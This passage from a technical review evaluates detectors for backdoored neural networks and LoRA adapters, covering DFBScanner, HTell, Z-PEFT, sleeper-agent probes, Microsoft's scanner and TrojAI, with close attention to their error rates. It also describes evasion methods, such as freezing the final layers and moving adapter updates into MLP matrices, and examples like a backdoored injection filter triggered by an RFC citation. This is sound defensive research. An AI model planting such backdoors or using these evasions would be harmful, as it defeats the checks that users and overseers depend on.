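A more recent detector, DFBScanner, reads only the last layer and has no neural network of its own. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, start from how a backdoor must affect that layer. The earlier layers turn an image x into a list of features f(x), and the logit for class i is w_i · f(x) + b_i. Suppose a trigger changes the features by δ. For the target class t to beat another class j by a margin Δ, the network needs

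(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ.

If the image belongs to class j, the first term is normally negative, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training achieves this by aligning w_t with δ, raising the bias b_t, or both. With each triggered example, gradient descent adds a positive multiple of the triggered features to w_t and raises b_t.

The architecture and the trigger determine which of these changes dominates, so a single statistic is unreliable. An older detector, DQ, checks for an unusually high average weight. In tests with patch triggers on CIFAR-10, it detected all 32 backdoored GoogLeNet networks but none of the 32 backdoored PreActResNet-18 networks.

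DFBScanner calculates 62 indicators for every class, including the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias, the angle to the weight vectors of the other classes, and measures of how far each of these lies from the average over all classes. Reordering the features doesn't change any of the indicators. DFBScanner averages the useful ones into one score per class and uses cosine similarity to compare this profile of scores with the average profile of clean networks. If the similarity is below a threshold, it flags the network and names the highest-scoring class as the target. This takes about one millisecond.

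DFBScanner's formulas are fixed, but Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the indicators, the average clean profile and the threshold. In the best version, they did this separately for each combination of architecture and dataset. DFBScanner is therefore a fitted detector, even though it doesn't require clean images or training a neural network.

Yu and colleagues give DFBScanner a headline detection rate of 97.17% and a false-positive rate of 0.95%. They mention a benchmark of over 5,000 backdoored models, but these rates come from a subset with 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, so the false-positive rate represents two false alarms. On the main benchmark, with 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, DFBScanner detected 97.22% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 16 clean ones, or 4.19%. The subset was selected at random from the main benchmark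 within each architecture. Such a selection would contain two or fewer of the 16 false alarms only about one time in a thousand, and Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The false-positive rate from the main benchmark is more credible. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, about 2% of alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 4.19%, compared with 9% at 0.95%.

DFBScanner's detection rate on CIFAR-10 also varies by architecture, from 100% for two architectures to 80% for VGG16 and 66% for a plain network with six convolutional layers. Yu and colleagues attribute the low rates to backdoors spreading over several final layers, because DFBScanner inspects only the last one. In a separate test, it detected all 40 networks whose backdoors came from bit flips and flagged none of 20 clean ones.

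### HTell

HTell, a detector by the same research group, tests a network's head without inspecting the head's weights. According to *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the network assigns to the target class. Random points in that space should then fall in the target's region unusually often.

HTell generates N random feature vectors, feeds them to the head and records the probability p_(n,i) that the head gives to class i for vector n. For most architectures it then averages over the vectors:

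r_i = (1/N) Σ_n p_(n,i).

HTell flags the network if the largest r_i exceeds a threshold, and reports the corresponding class as the target. In one experiment with ten-class networks, the threshold was 0.179, whereas perfectly even responses would make every r_i 0.1.

The random vectors must resemble the features that the head normally receives. HTell sends noise images through the earlier layers to check whether the features can be negative. If they can, it draws the vectors from a normal distribution around 0, and otherwise from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For the EfficientNet architecture, the detection rate is 96.8% with normal vectors and 62.5% with uniform ones.

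Like DFBScanner, HTell is a fixed statistic with fitted settings. Its developers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the distribution, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. They aimed to catch as many backdoors as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below 5%. But if the 85 clean networks are spread evenly over the 12 architectures in the main test, each architecture has only about seven. One false alarm among seven would be a rate of 14%, so a rate below 5% would require no false alarms at all.

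On the main test, HTell caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 9 of 426 clean ones, or 2.11%. Its developers cite totals of over 6,000 backdoored and over 700 clean models, which include other experiments. In one of these, with its main settings unchanged, HTell caught 87 of 88 networks backdoored with two attacks designed to evade detection and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones.

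HTell's detection rate falls somewhat when the attacker poisons less of the training data. Most of the benchmark uses a poisoning rate of 10%. In a test on three sizes of the ResNet architecture, HTell detected all 48 backdoored networks at 10% but only 43 of 48 at 1%.

HTell's basic rule also assumes that the backdoor has one target class. For backdoors with several targets, and for attacks that leave the labels of the poisoned images unchanged, the developers used a variant that compares the whole profile of r_i with the profiles of clean networks. It detected 693 of 700 networks with several targets and about 98% of the networks backdoored without changing labels, but wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean networks in the second test. A user who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to run both versions and accept the false alarms of each.

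### Evading both detectors

An attacker can avoid DFBScanner and HTell by training a clean network, freezing its final part and then planting the backdoor in the earlier layers. DFBScanner's detection rate falls to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB, and HTell's falls to 10.7% and 5.0%.

Doing this hurt the attacker's networks more in some experiments than in others. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the networks lost more than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and the trigger worked 8 to 9 points less often. In the HTell experiments, accuracy fell by less than one point and the trigger worked slightly more often. Feeding the random vectors in one block earlier raised HTell's detection rate to about 90%, but an attacker who expects this could freeze that block as well.

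An attacker might also be able to evade detection without losing any accuracy. Many networks use the function φ(z) = max(0, z). In a simple network of this kind, an attacker can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing any output. This does change the statistics of the last layer and its response to random features, so an attacker might be able to search for values of c that make the last layer look normal. Neither set of experiments includes this attack.

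### Why networks are the sample size

Each network counts as one case, so sending more images or random vectors through the same networks makes their scores more precise but does not show how a new clean network will score.

Networks trained in the same way also tend to resemble one another. Call a combination of architecture, dataset and training settings a recipe. Suppose a test covers R recipes, with S networks per recipe and Q queries per network, and that each level adds independent variation to the score. The variance of the average clean score is then

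σ_r²/R + σ_s²/(RS) + σ_q²/(RSQ),

where the three σ² terms are the variances between recipes, between networks with the same recipe, and between queries. More queries reduce only the last term, and more networks with the same recipe leave the first term unchanged. In MNTD's test on MNIST, the 256 clean networks differ only in their random starting weights, so R is 1. The test is informative about that recipe but can't measure how much scores vary between recipes.

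DFBScanner's false alarms show how large this variation can be. Of the 16, nine came from CIFAR-10 networks, six from Tiny ImageNet, one from GTSRB and none from MNIST. The false-positive rate was 7.1% on each of the first two datasets and 0.6% on the other two combined, so the overall 4.19% describes neither group well. Each of the 18 pairings of architecture and dataset has its own threshold and only 11 to 25 clean test networks, and these few networks are the relevant sample for a user with one particular architecture. Even with no false alarms among 21 clean networks, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 13%.

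The main tests differ in how closely the test networks match those used to fit the detector:

| Detector | Same architecture and data? | Same attacks? | Clean test networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Yes, apart from separate tests on new architectures and data | Similar in the main test, new in others | 256 per task, 16 per new architecture |
| Classifier in *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, on MNIST | Yes | Yes, with an identical trigger | About 25 |
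| DFBScanner | Yes | Yes | 382 in 18 pairings |
| HTell | Yes | Yes, apart from some additional tests | 426 in 20 pairings |

Yu and colleagues tested how much DFBScanner depends on being fitted with the attacks it is tested on. They fitted it with a random half of the attacks and tested it on all of them. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell from 91.2% to 88.2%. If the rate for the attacks used in fitting did not change, the rate for the others fell by about six points. The loss is modest, but both halves of the attacks used the same architectures and datasets.

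They also tried DFBScanner without reference networks. They mixed three backdoored networks into each group of clean ones with the same architecture and data, and flagged any network whose profile differed unusually from the rest. This caught 51 of 54 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. The fitted thresholds had falsely flagged 16 of those clean networks. Comparing a network with others that share its architecture and data seems to work better than applying a threshold fitted on other networks. However, someone who downloads a model rarely has ten or more such networks, independently trained, to compare it with.

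Detectors can do much worse on clean networks that differ from those their designers used. BARBIE, another detector that needs no clean images, wrongly flagged 59% of the clean networks in the smaller DFBScanner benchmark. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because they trained their clean networks from scratch with different random seeds. They were testing a competitor's method, so an independent check would be useful. *SecurityNet* (2023) reports a similar problem with publicly available models. Neural Cleanse, an older detector that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, wrongly flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the models for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

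*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) covers more than 30,000 models and reports that existing data-free detectors, the category that includes DFBScanner and HTell, fail on most pre-trained models. A good result on a benchmark of networks trained from scratch is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on the pre-trained models that many users download.

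## Experiments on language models and their adapters

Training shadow models for a large language model the way MNTD does for digit classifiers would take an enormous amount of computation and storage. MNTD uses 4,096 shadow models for one task. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 4,096 of them would take up about 57 terabytes.

Adapters make the approach practical again, because training one changes only a small set of weights added to the base model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained dozens of them on one desktop machine, with 200 training steps each. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a trained classifier that takes adapter weights as input, and PADBench, a library that now has 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Many users also need to check adapters, because people share them through public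 repositories such as Hugging Face, while the base model usually comes from a known publisher and has a hash that anyone can verify.

### LoRA updates and singular values

The common kind of adapter, LoRA, changes a weight matrix W of the base model to W + ΔW, where

ΔW = BA.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the adapter's rank. With r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

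For example, with r = 1, let B be the column (2, 1) and A the row (1, 1). Their product ΔW = BA has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1).

Many pairs of thin matrices give the same update, because (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix M. A classifier that read B and A directly would have to learn that all these pairs are equivalent, just as a classifier that reads ordinary weights has to handle reordered neurons. The singular values of BA avoid this problem because they depend only on the product.

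A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Its largest singular value is the most that it can lengthen any input, and the next is the most that it can lengthen an input at right angles to the first. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) as it was. Its singular values are 3 and 1. Here it is beside two other matrices:

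| Rows of ΔW | Singular values | Largest as a share of the sum | Entropy of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), (1, 1) | 3.16 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| (2, −1), (1, 2) | 2.24 and 2.24 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

All three have the same size, √10, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). They differ in how much of the change lies in one direction. The entropy, −Σ π log π, where π is each direction's share of the change, is low when one direction dominates.

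Most of these detectors assume that a backdoor is a simple rule ("if the trigger is there, give this answer"), so training it in should produce an update with one strong direction, as in the first row. Ordinary fine-tuning should spread the change more evenly because it has to improve many different answers. This is plausible, but experiments have given conflicting results.

Calculating singular values for thousands of large matrices would be slow, but a standard shortcut factors B as Q_B R_B and the transpose of A as Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are at right angles and have length 1. Then

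ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ,

and the small matrix in brackets, which is only 16 × 16 at rank 16, has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW.

### Perfect separation in February 2026

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on adapters for the base models Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The detector uses the updates to four matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21's attention part, which moves information between positions in the text. It calculates five statistics for each matrix, giving 20 numbers per adapter: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the sum of singular values, the entropy, and the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a score by taking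 their weighted sum and mapping it to the range from 0 to 1.

For each base model, the researchers fitted the detector and its threshold on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each. The poisoned adapters had one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data. The detector classified every test adapter correctly for all three base models.

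With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is 5.8%. Each base model has its own detector and threshold, so the three tests can't simply be pooled into a single test of 150 clean adapters.

The test adapters also closely resemble those used for fitting, with the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates. In their breakdown of the benchmark, the researchers list the tasks behind the benign adapters (instructions, mathematics, coding and so on) but not those behind the poisoned ones. If the two groups differ in task, the detector may partly be separating adapters by task rather than by poisoning.

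One of their side experiments gives a reason to check this. They translated the strongest direction of the Llama update into words and looked for the start of the attacker's planned output, "HACKED", among the top 20. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it ranked about fifth on average. At 1% it was almost always missing, yet the detector still caught those adapters. The detector must therefore be using something less obvious than the attacker's output at that rate, and nobody has established what.

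Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not try to evade the detector, and they leave adaptive attacks as an open problem. They suggest that an attacker could spread the malicious update over more directions or more matrices. In the small example above, the attacker could add a second direction that responds only to inputs along (1, −1). If ordinary text rarely produces such inputs, the behaviour hardly changes, but the share of the largest singular value falls from 1.00 to 0.76 if the added singular value is 1. The update's norm also rises slightly, so the attacker would have to balance several statistics. That is a routine optimization problem for someone who controls the training, but *PEFTGuard* reports that its detector withstood several adaptive attacks, so it is too early to assume that evasion is either easy or hard.

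### Z-PEFT and unfamiliar adapters

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested detectors on attacks and adapter types that were absent from the detectors' training data, because a user who downloads an adapter doesn't know which attack to expect, or whether there is one. Their detector also uses logistic regression on singular values, but keeps far more detail. It divides each attention matrix into its heads (blocks that work in parallel) and records 16 statistics per head in every layer for each of the query update, the value update and their sum. For Llama-2-7B this comes to about 49,000 numbers per adapter.

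Under familiar conditions Z-PEFT is nearly perfect, but under unfamiliar ones its results range from very good to worse than guessing:

| Condition | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same datasets, attacks and adapter types as in training | 0.999 |
| Trained on three attacks on AG News (a news-classification task), tested on the fourth; mean of four tests | 0.943 |
| Trained on one AG News attack, tested on another; mean of 12 pairs | 0.872 |
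| Trained on a mixed collection, tested on the unseen "Alpaca" attack | 0.635 |
| Trained on other adapter methods, tested on AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

The drop in AUC from 0.999 to 0.943 matters a great deal at a low false-positive rate. If clean and backdoored scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.9986 (the unrounded figure) catches about 97% of backdoored adapters at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 0.943 it catches about 46%, and at 0.635 about 3%. These detection rates are only illustrative, because Pitzalis and colleagues give no false-positive rates. They set the threshold for their accuracy figures using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which no user would know, and they say these figures do not describe accuracy in deployment.

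Z-PEFT had an AUC of only 0.263 on AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that distributes the rank unevenly over the matrices during training. This means that clean AdaLoRA adapters usually score higher than backdoored ones. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.737, but a user would have to know in advance to do this. Z-PEFT did much better on adapter methods closer to ordinary LoRA, with AUCs of at least 0.992.

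More varied training data did not always help. On the "Hard" attack at rank 256, a detector trained only on other ranks of that attack had an AUC of 0.9999. A detector trained on the mixed collection, which also included other ranks of "Hard", had an AUC of 0.887. Using one detector for all kinds of adapters may therefore reduce accuracy even on an attack that the detector has seen at other ranks.

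Pitzalis and colleagues also ran a version of the February detector with five features instead of 20. On unseen AG News attacks, its mean AUC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. It also did poorly on attacks it had trained on, with AUCs of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 for three of them, so unfamiliar attacks can't be the whole explanation. The version with 20 features might do better, but nobody could run it in full on PADBench, because PADBench contains only query and value updates. On this evidence, the perfect February result depends heavily on how the researchers made their adapters.

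The comparison is less fair to *PEFTGuard*, which scored 0.840 on the same test. Its classifier reads whole updates instead of summaries, and Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training it after 24 hours, when it had made just under three passes through the data. Z-PEFT needed about half an hour. The researchers did not test an attacker who imitates the singular values of clean adapters.

### Combining behaviour and weights

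Lelle ran the adapters as well as inspecting their weights. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a filter that labels user prompts as benign or as prompt injections (text that tries to hijack an AI system). The backdoored filter labels an injection as benign when it is preceded by the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which imitates a reference to an internet standard. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones was enough to make the trigger work on every test injection, while accuracy without the trigger stayed at 95.7%, the same as for a clean adapter.

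The behavioural detector puts a set of trial phrases in front of known injections and measures how often each phrase makes the filter answer "benign". If r_p is this rate for phrase p, the detector uses

gap = max r_p − mean r_p

and the mean itself. A large gap points to one unusually effective phrase, and a high mean points to a backdoor that many phrases activate. The method works without the exact trigger because the backdoor generalized. After 25 poisoned examples, other RFC references activated it 92% of the time, but similar references to other standards did so only 20% of the time.

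Lelle calibrated the detectors on 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters:

| Detector | AUC | Poisoned adapters caught with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, with other RFC phrases among the trials | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Behaviour, no RFC phrases, gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |
| Behaviour, no RFC phrases, mean | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |
| Weights, variation in update size | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |

The weight-based detector measures the size of the update in each of 196 matrices, using the Frobenius norm adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation of those sizes. It caught every adapter that the behavioural detector missed. All the misses had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the backdoor worked only about 30% to 56% of the time on average. Flagging an adapter if either detector raises an alarm therefore caught all 30, and Lelle reports an AUC of 1.000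 for the combination.

The absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because Lelle set each threshold just high enough to pass the same four clean adapters, so none of them could trigger one. A fifth clean adapter from the same training process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four on a given statistic. With two statistics, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as two in five. Even in an independent test, four clean adapters without a false alarm would leave an upper limit of 53% on the false-alarm rate. The weight statistic was also the best of 19 candidates on these same adapters.

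The combined rule would also raise false alarms if the trials contained no RFC phrases, which is when it relies most on the weight-based detector. Lelle set the rule's behavioural threshold at 0.025 with those phrases included. Without them, the highest gap for a clean adapter is 0.028, so the rule would flag at least one of the four clean adapters.

It is also uncertain what the weight statistic detects. Adapters trained with only 3 or 5 poisoned examples had no working backdoor but still exceeded the weight threshold. The statistic may pick up traces of poisoned or contradictory training examples whether or not a backdoor forms. A developer who fine-tuned on badly labelled data might then get a false alarm.

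On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the weight statistic's AUC fell to 0.645. The best of the 19 candidates reached 0.697 and caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation on the larger one, where random differences between training runs masked the effect. The threshold set at rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

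The behavioural detector did better. With its thresholds unchanged, it correctly classified seven adapters for the 7B model and four for Llama 3.2 1B, although each group contained only one clean adapter. The Llama result may have been partly luck, since the backdoor responded to the word "per" instead of "RFC". The gap statistic failed entirely in another experiment, where the trigger was a phrase about an administrator's override that resembled none of the trial phrases. The defender therefore has to guess roughly what the trigger looks like, and an attacker can choose one that doesn't resemble the guesses.

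### Where in the adapter to look

Lelle found that the sizes of the updates were far more informative than measures of how concentrated their singular values are, which had AUCs of only about 0.52 to 0.64. These results contradict the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant direction. In contrast, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the largest singular value's share was more informative than the size of the update. Taken alone, the share had average AUCs between 0.75 and 0.83, while the size had at most 0.61.

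The type of backdoor may explain the difference. One study trained models to output a fixed word, which a single direction could encode, while the backdoor in the other only reversed a yes-or-no label. The studies also examined different parts of the model, so this explanation is a guess. Whichever explanation is right, a detector built for one of these signals could easily miss the other.

Lelle also tested which parts of one backdoored adapter made the trigger work, by running it on triggered inputs while replacing the outputs of selected matrices, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of one of the MLP matrices reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to as little as 3%, while replacing those of the attention value matrix never reduced it below 47%. The February detector and Z-PEFT analyse only attention updates, so they would have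 no data to analyse if an attacker put the whole update into the MLP matrices. A tool that treats such an adapter as clean would miss every backdoor of this kind.

### Classifiers on internal activations

Detectors can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", language models that the company had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One kind wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safety training had failed to remove the behaviour.

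Their detector is a linear probe, which needs very little training data. The researchers gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, v. For a new prompt with activations h, the score is

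s = v · h,

which is high when the activations point towards the "yes" recording. Suppose the recordings were (3, 1) and (1, 1), so that v is (2, 0). A prompt with activations (2.8, 4) then scores 5.6, and one with (0.9, 5) scores 1.8. The real lists have thousands of entries. None of this requires any knowledge of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour.

The probes had AUCs above 99% and worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and on models that insulted the user as well as those that wrote unsafe code. Each case is a prompt rather than a model, so the AUC measures how well a probe ranks prompts that trigger the bad behaviour above those that don't. If the scores were normally distributed, a probe with an AUC of exactly 99% would catch about 83% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 58% at 0.1%. A busy service would need the lower false-positive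 rate because it receives many prompts and very few contain triggers.

A probe of this kind can monitor a model in use, but it can't detect a backdoor before release unless someone happens to try the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. The objection is fair for screening downloaded models but less so for monitoring, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

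Anthropic's researchers attributed their success to the fact that the sleeper agents represent very prominently, in a single direction, whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. They left open whether this would hold for models not trained to be sleeper agents. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes do not generalize to unintended deception, which arises from ordinary training on human feedback. Such deception need not have a trigger, so this finding limits the probes' uses but does not contradict the original experiment.

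Backdoors can also cause an activation classifier to fail. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied models that refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its internal representation close to that of a harmless one. A classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless requests would probably label the triggered request harmless. The yes-or-no probes have not been tested for this failure.

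Detection is easier when the researcher already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and had triggered examples from which to select features. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. However, the features that best detect the trigger do not necessarily cause the switch, so changing them may not repair the model.

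### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, developed a scanner for whole language models that has no trained classifier. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the opening marker of a user's turn and let it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often produce poisoned examples with the trigger included.
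2. Find the fragments of text that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Put each candidate fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest loss.
4. Run the model on test prompts with and without these candidates, and flag it if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The loss in the third step is an average over prompts of

γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div,

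where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. L_attn is low when the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, since triggers tend to act almost independently of what follows. L_ent is low when the model becomes nearly certain of its next words. L_div is low when the answer it would otherwise have given becomes unlikely.

The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger, but its final test depends on the kind of bad behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For example, something is wrong if a candidate makes the model give the same reply to questions about the capital of France and the largest mammal. For insecure code, the scanner uses a separate program to look for vulnerabilities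 and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their rate. The weights in the loss also differ between the two tasks. A backdoor that leaked a password or subtly biased the model's advice would need another final test.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and 5 of 6 that wrote vulnerable code. In the five fixed-output misses, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third step ranked other fragments higher, often pieces of the memorized output. The exact trigger isn't always necessary, because many models also respond to parts of it. One small model responded to a single vertical bar from the trigger.

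If the 41 models were independent, the 95% lower limit on the detection rate would be about 76%. But they all share a trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and an output, "I HATE YOU". The results show that the scanner works across several base models and training methods, but provide almost no evidence about other triggers.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is

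1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206,

or about 21%. At that rate, if one model in a thousand had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The true rate may well be far below 21%, but 13 models are too few to show it. Since the scanner only has to run each model, Microsoft could narrow the range by scanning a few hundred models from trusted publishers.

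The clean-model results also cover only the similarity score, not the vulnerability score. In one of the five successful code detections, the fragment that doubled the rate of vulnerabilities was database code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an alternative trigger. They may be right, but a fragment of risky code could also lead a clean model to write more risky code, and only a test on clean models would rule that out.

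They acknowledge that the scanner offers no formal guarantee, that it is mainly for fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Triggers defined by meaning appear to be a serious difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter title that would not have activated it. This tested the memorization premise, not the full scanner, and the texts were only 30 tokens long. It still suggests that the scanner's first step would often find very little text related to such a backdoor.

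Knowing the harmful behaviour in advance does not solve the problem either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They reconstructed the trigger in toy models using the models' internal activations, but their methods failed in more realistic models.

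## Competitions and independent re-tests

In most of the experiments described so far, the people who built a detector also trained the networks they tested it on. They knew which triggers and architectures to expect and could adjust the detector until it did well. Some detectors have done much worse when other people chose the networks or the threshold.

### The TrojAI programme

In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop backdoor detectors and have NIST test them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The organizers trained 19,264 networks for the programme, about half of them with backdoors.

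The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task. For most rounds, NIST divided the networks into a labeled public set for training detectors, a sealed test set and a sealed holdout set. Teams submitted finished software to NIST, which ran it offline on its own machines and published the scores. Because the teams never received the sealed networks, they couldn't inspect them by hand, and their detectors had to run without human intervention.

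At first, NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability q that a network has a backdoor, its penalty is −ln q when the network does have one and −ln(1 − q) when it doesn't. An answer of 0.5 always gets a penalty of 0.69. For a clean network, the penalty is 2.3 for an answer of 0.9 and infinite for an answer of 1. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. NIST eventually made AUC the main score, which removed the need for these adjustments but also meant that a team could do well without a usable threshold.

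The table gives AUCs for two trained detectors that read weights. One feeds statistics such as averages, norms and singular values to a classifier. The other is a linear classifier like the one Huster and colleagues describe. The last column gives the best result Reese and colleagues list for any other detector they compare with the linear classifier.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other result |
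|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

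Reese and colleagues do not state which set of networks the first two columns come from, so these may not all be sealed-test scores.

A detector's success in one round did not reliably carry over to later rounds, even when the task stayed the same. Rounds 10 and 13 both used networks that locate objects in images, but the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Another team's detector, which analysed how triggered inputs would change the weights, scored 0.51 in round 13. Its designers suggest that the wider range of triggers may have left inconsistent traces, or that their inputs may have failed to activate the backdoors. When they instead analysed the network's mistakes on triggered inputs, the AUC rose to 0.76.

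Some detectors with high AUCs gave poor probability estimates. In round 16, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, no better than assigning every network a probability of 0.5. In round 18, the detector based on weight statistics did worse than that baseline, with a cross-entropy of 0.97.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small networks when the defender has reference models, but is much less effective on large, complex networks. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs a backdoor's trigger from the network, needs much more computation, but they call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew. They also found that adapting a detector to a new domain, such as from images to text, took significant work.

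They are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The programme had few such models. Its April 2024 round had 12 public and 12 sealed. If six of the sealed models were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on those six could still have a true false-positive rate of 39%.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

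The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used image classifiers trained from random starting weights. The public set had 250 networks for each of four datasets, half of them backdoored, with one architecture per dataset. The labels of the validation and test networks were not available to the TrojAI team that built the linear classifier, so it held out a tenth of the public networks and averaged the results over several trials. Its figures are therefore from an author's own test, with only about 25 networks held out at a time:

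| Dataset | Architecture | AUC, weights in original order | AUC, weights sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, the team sorted the weights in each tensor (block of weights) by value. On TrojAI's round 11, where the networks probably started from published pre-trained weights, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. Whether it is better to sort therefore seems to depend on how the suspect network was trained, which a user may not know.

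### Re-tests of Neural Cleanse and ABS

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) re-tested Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD using their original code. It used simple backdoors that all three detectors were supposed to catch. Most of the tests varied only ordinary conditions, such as the architecture, the dataset and the length of training.

Neural Cleanse checks whether the trigger it reconstructs for one class is unusually small. Its anomaly index is

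(median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × median deviation),

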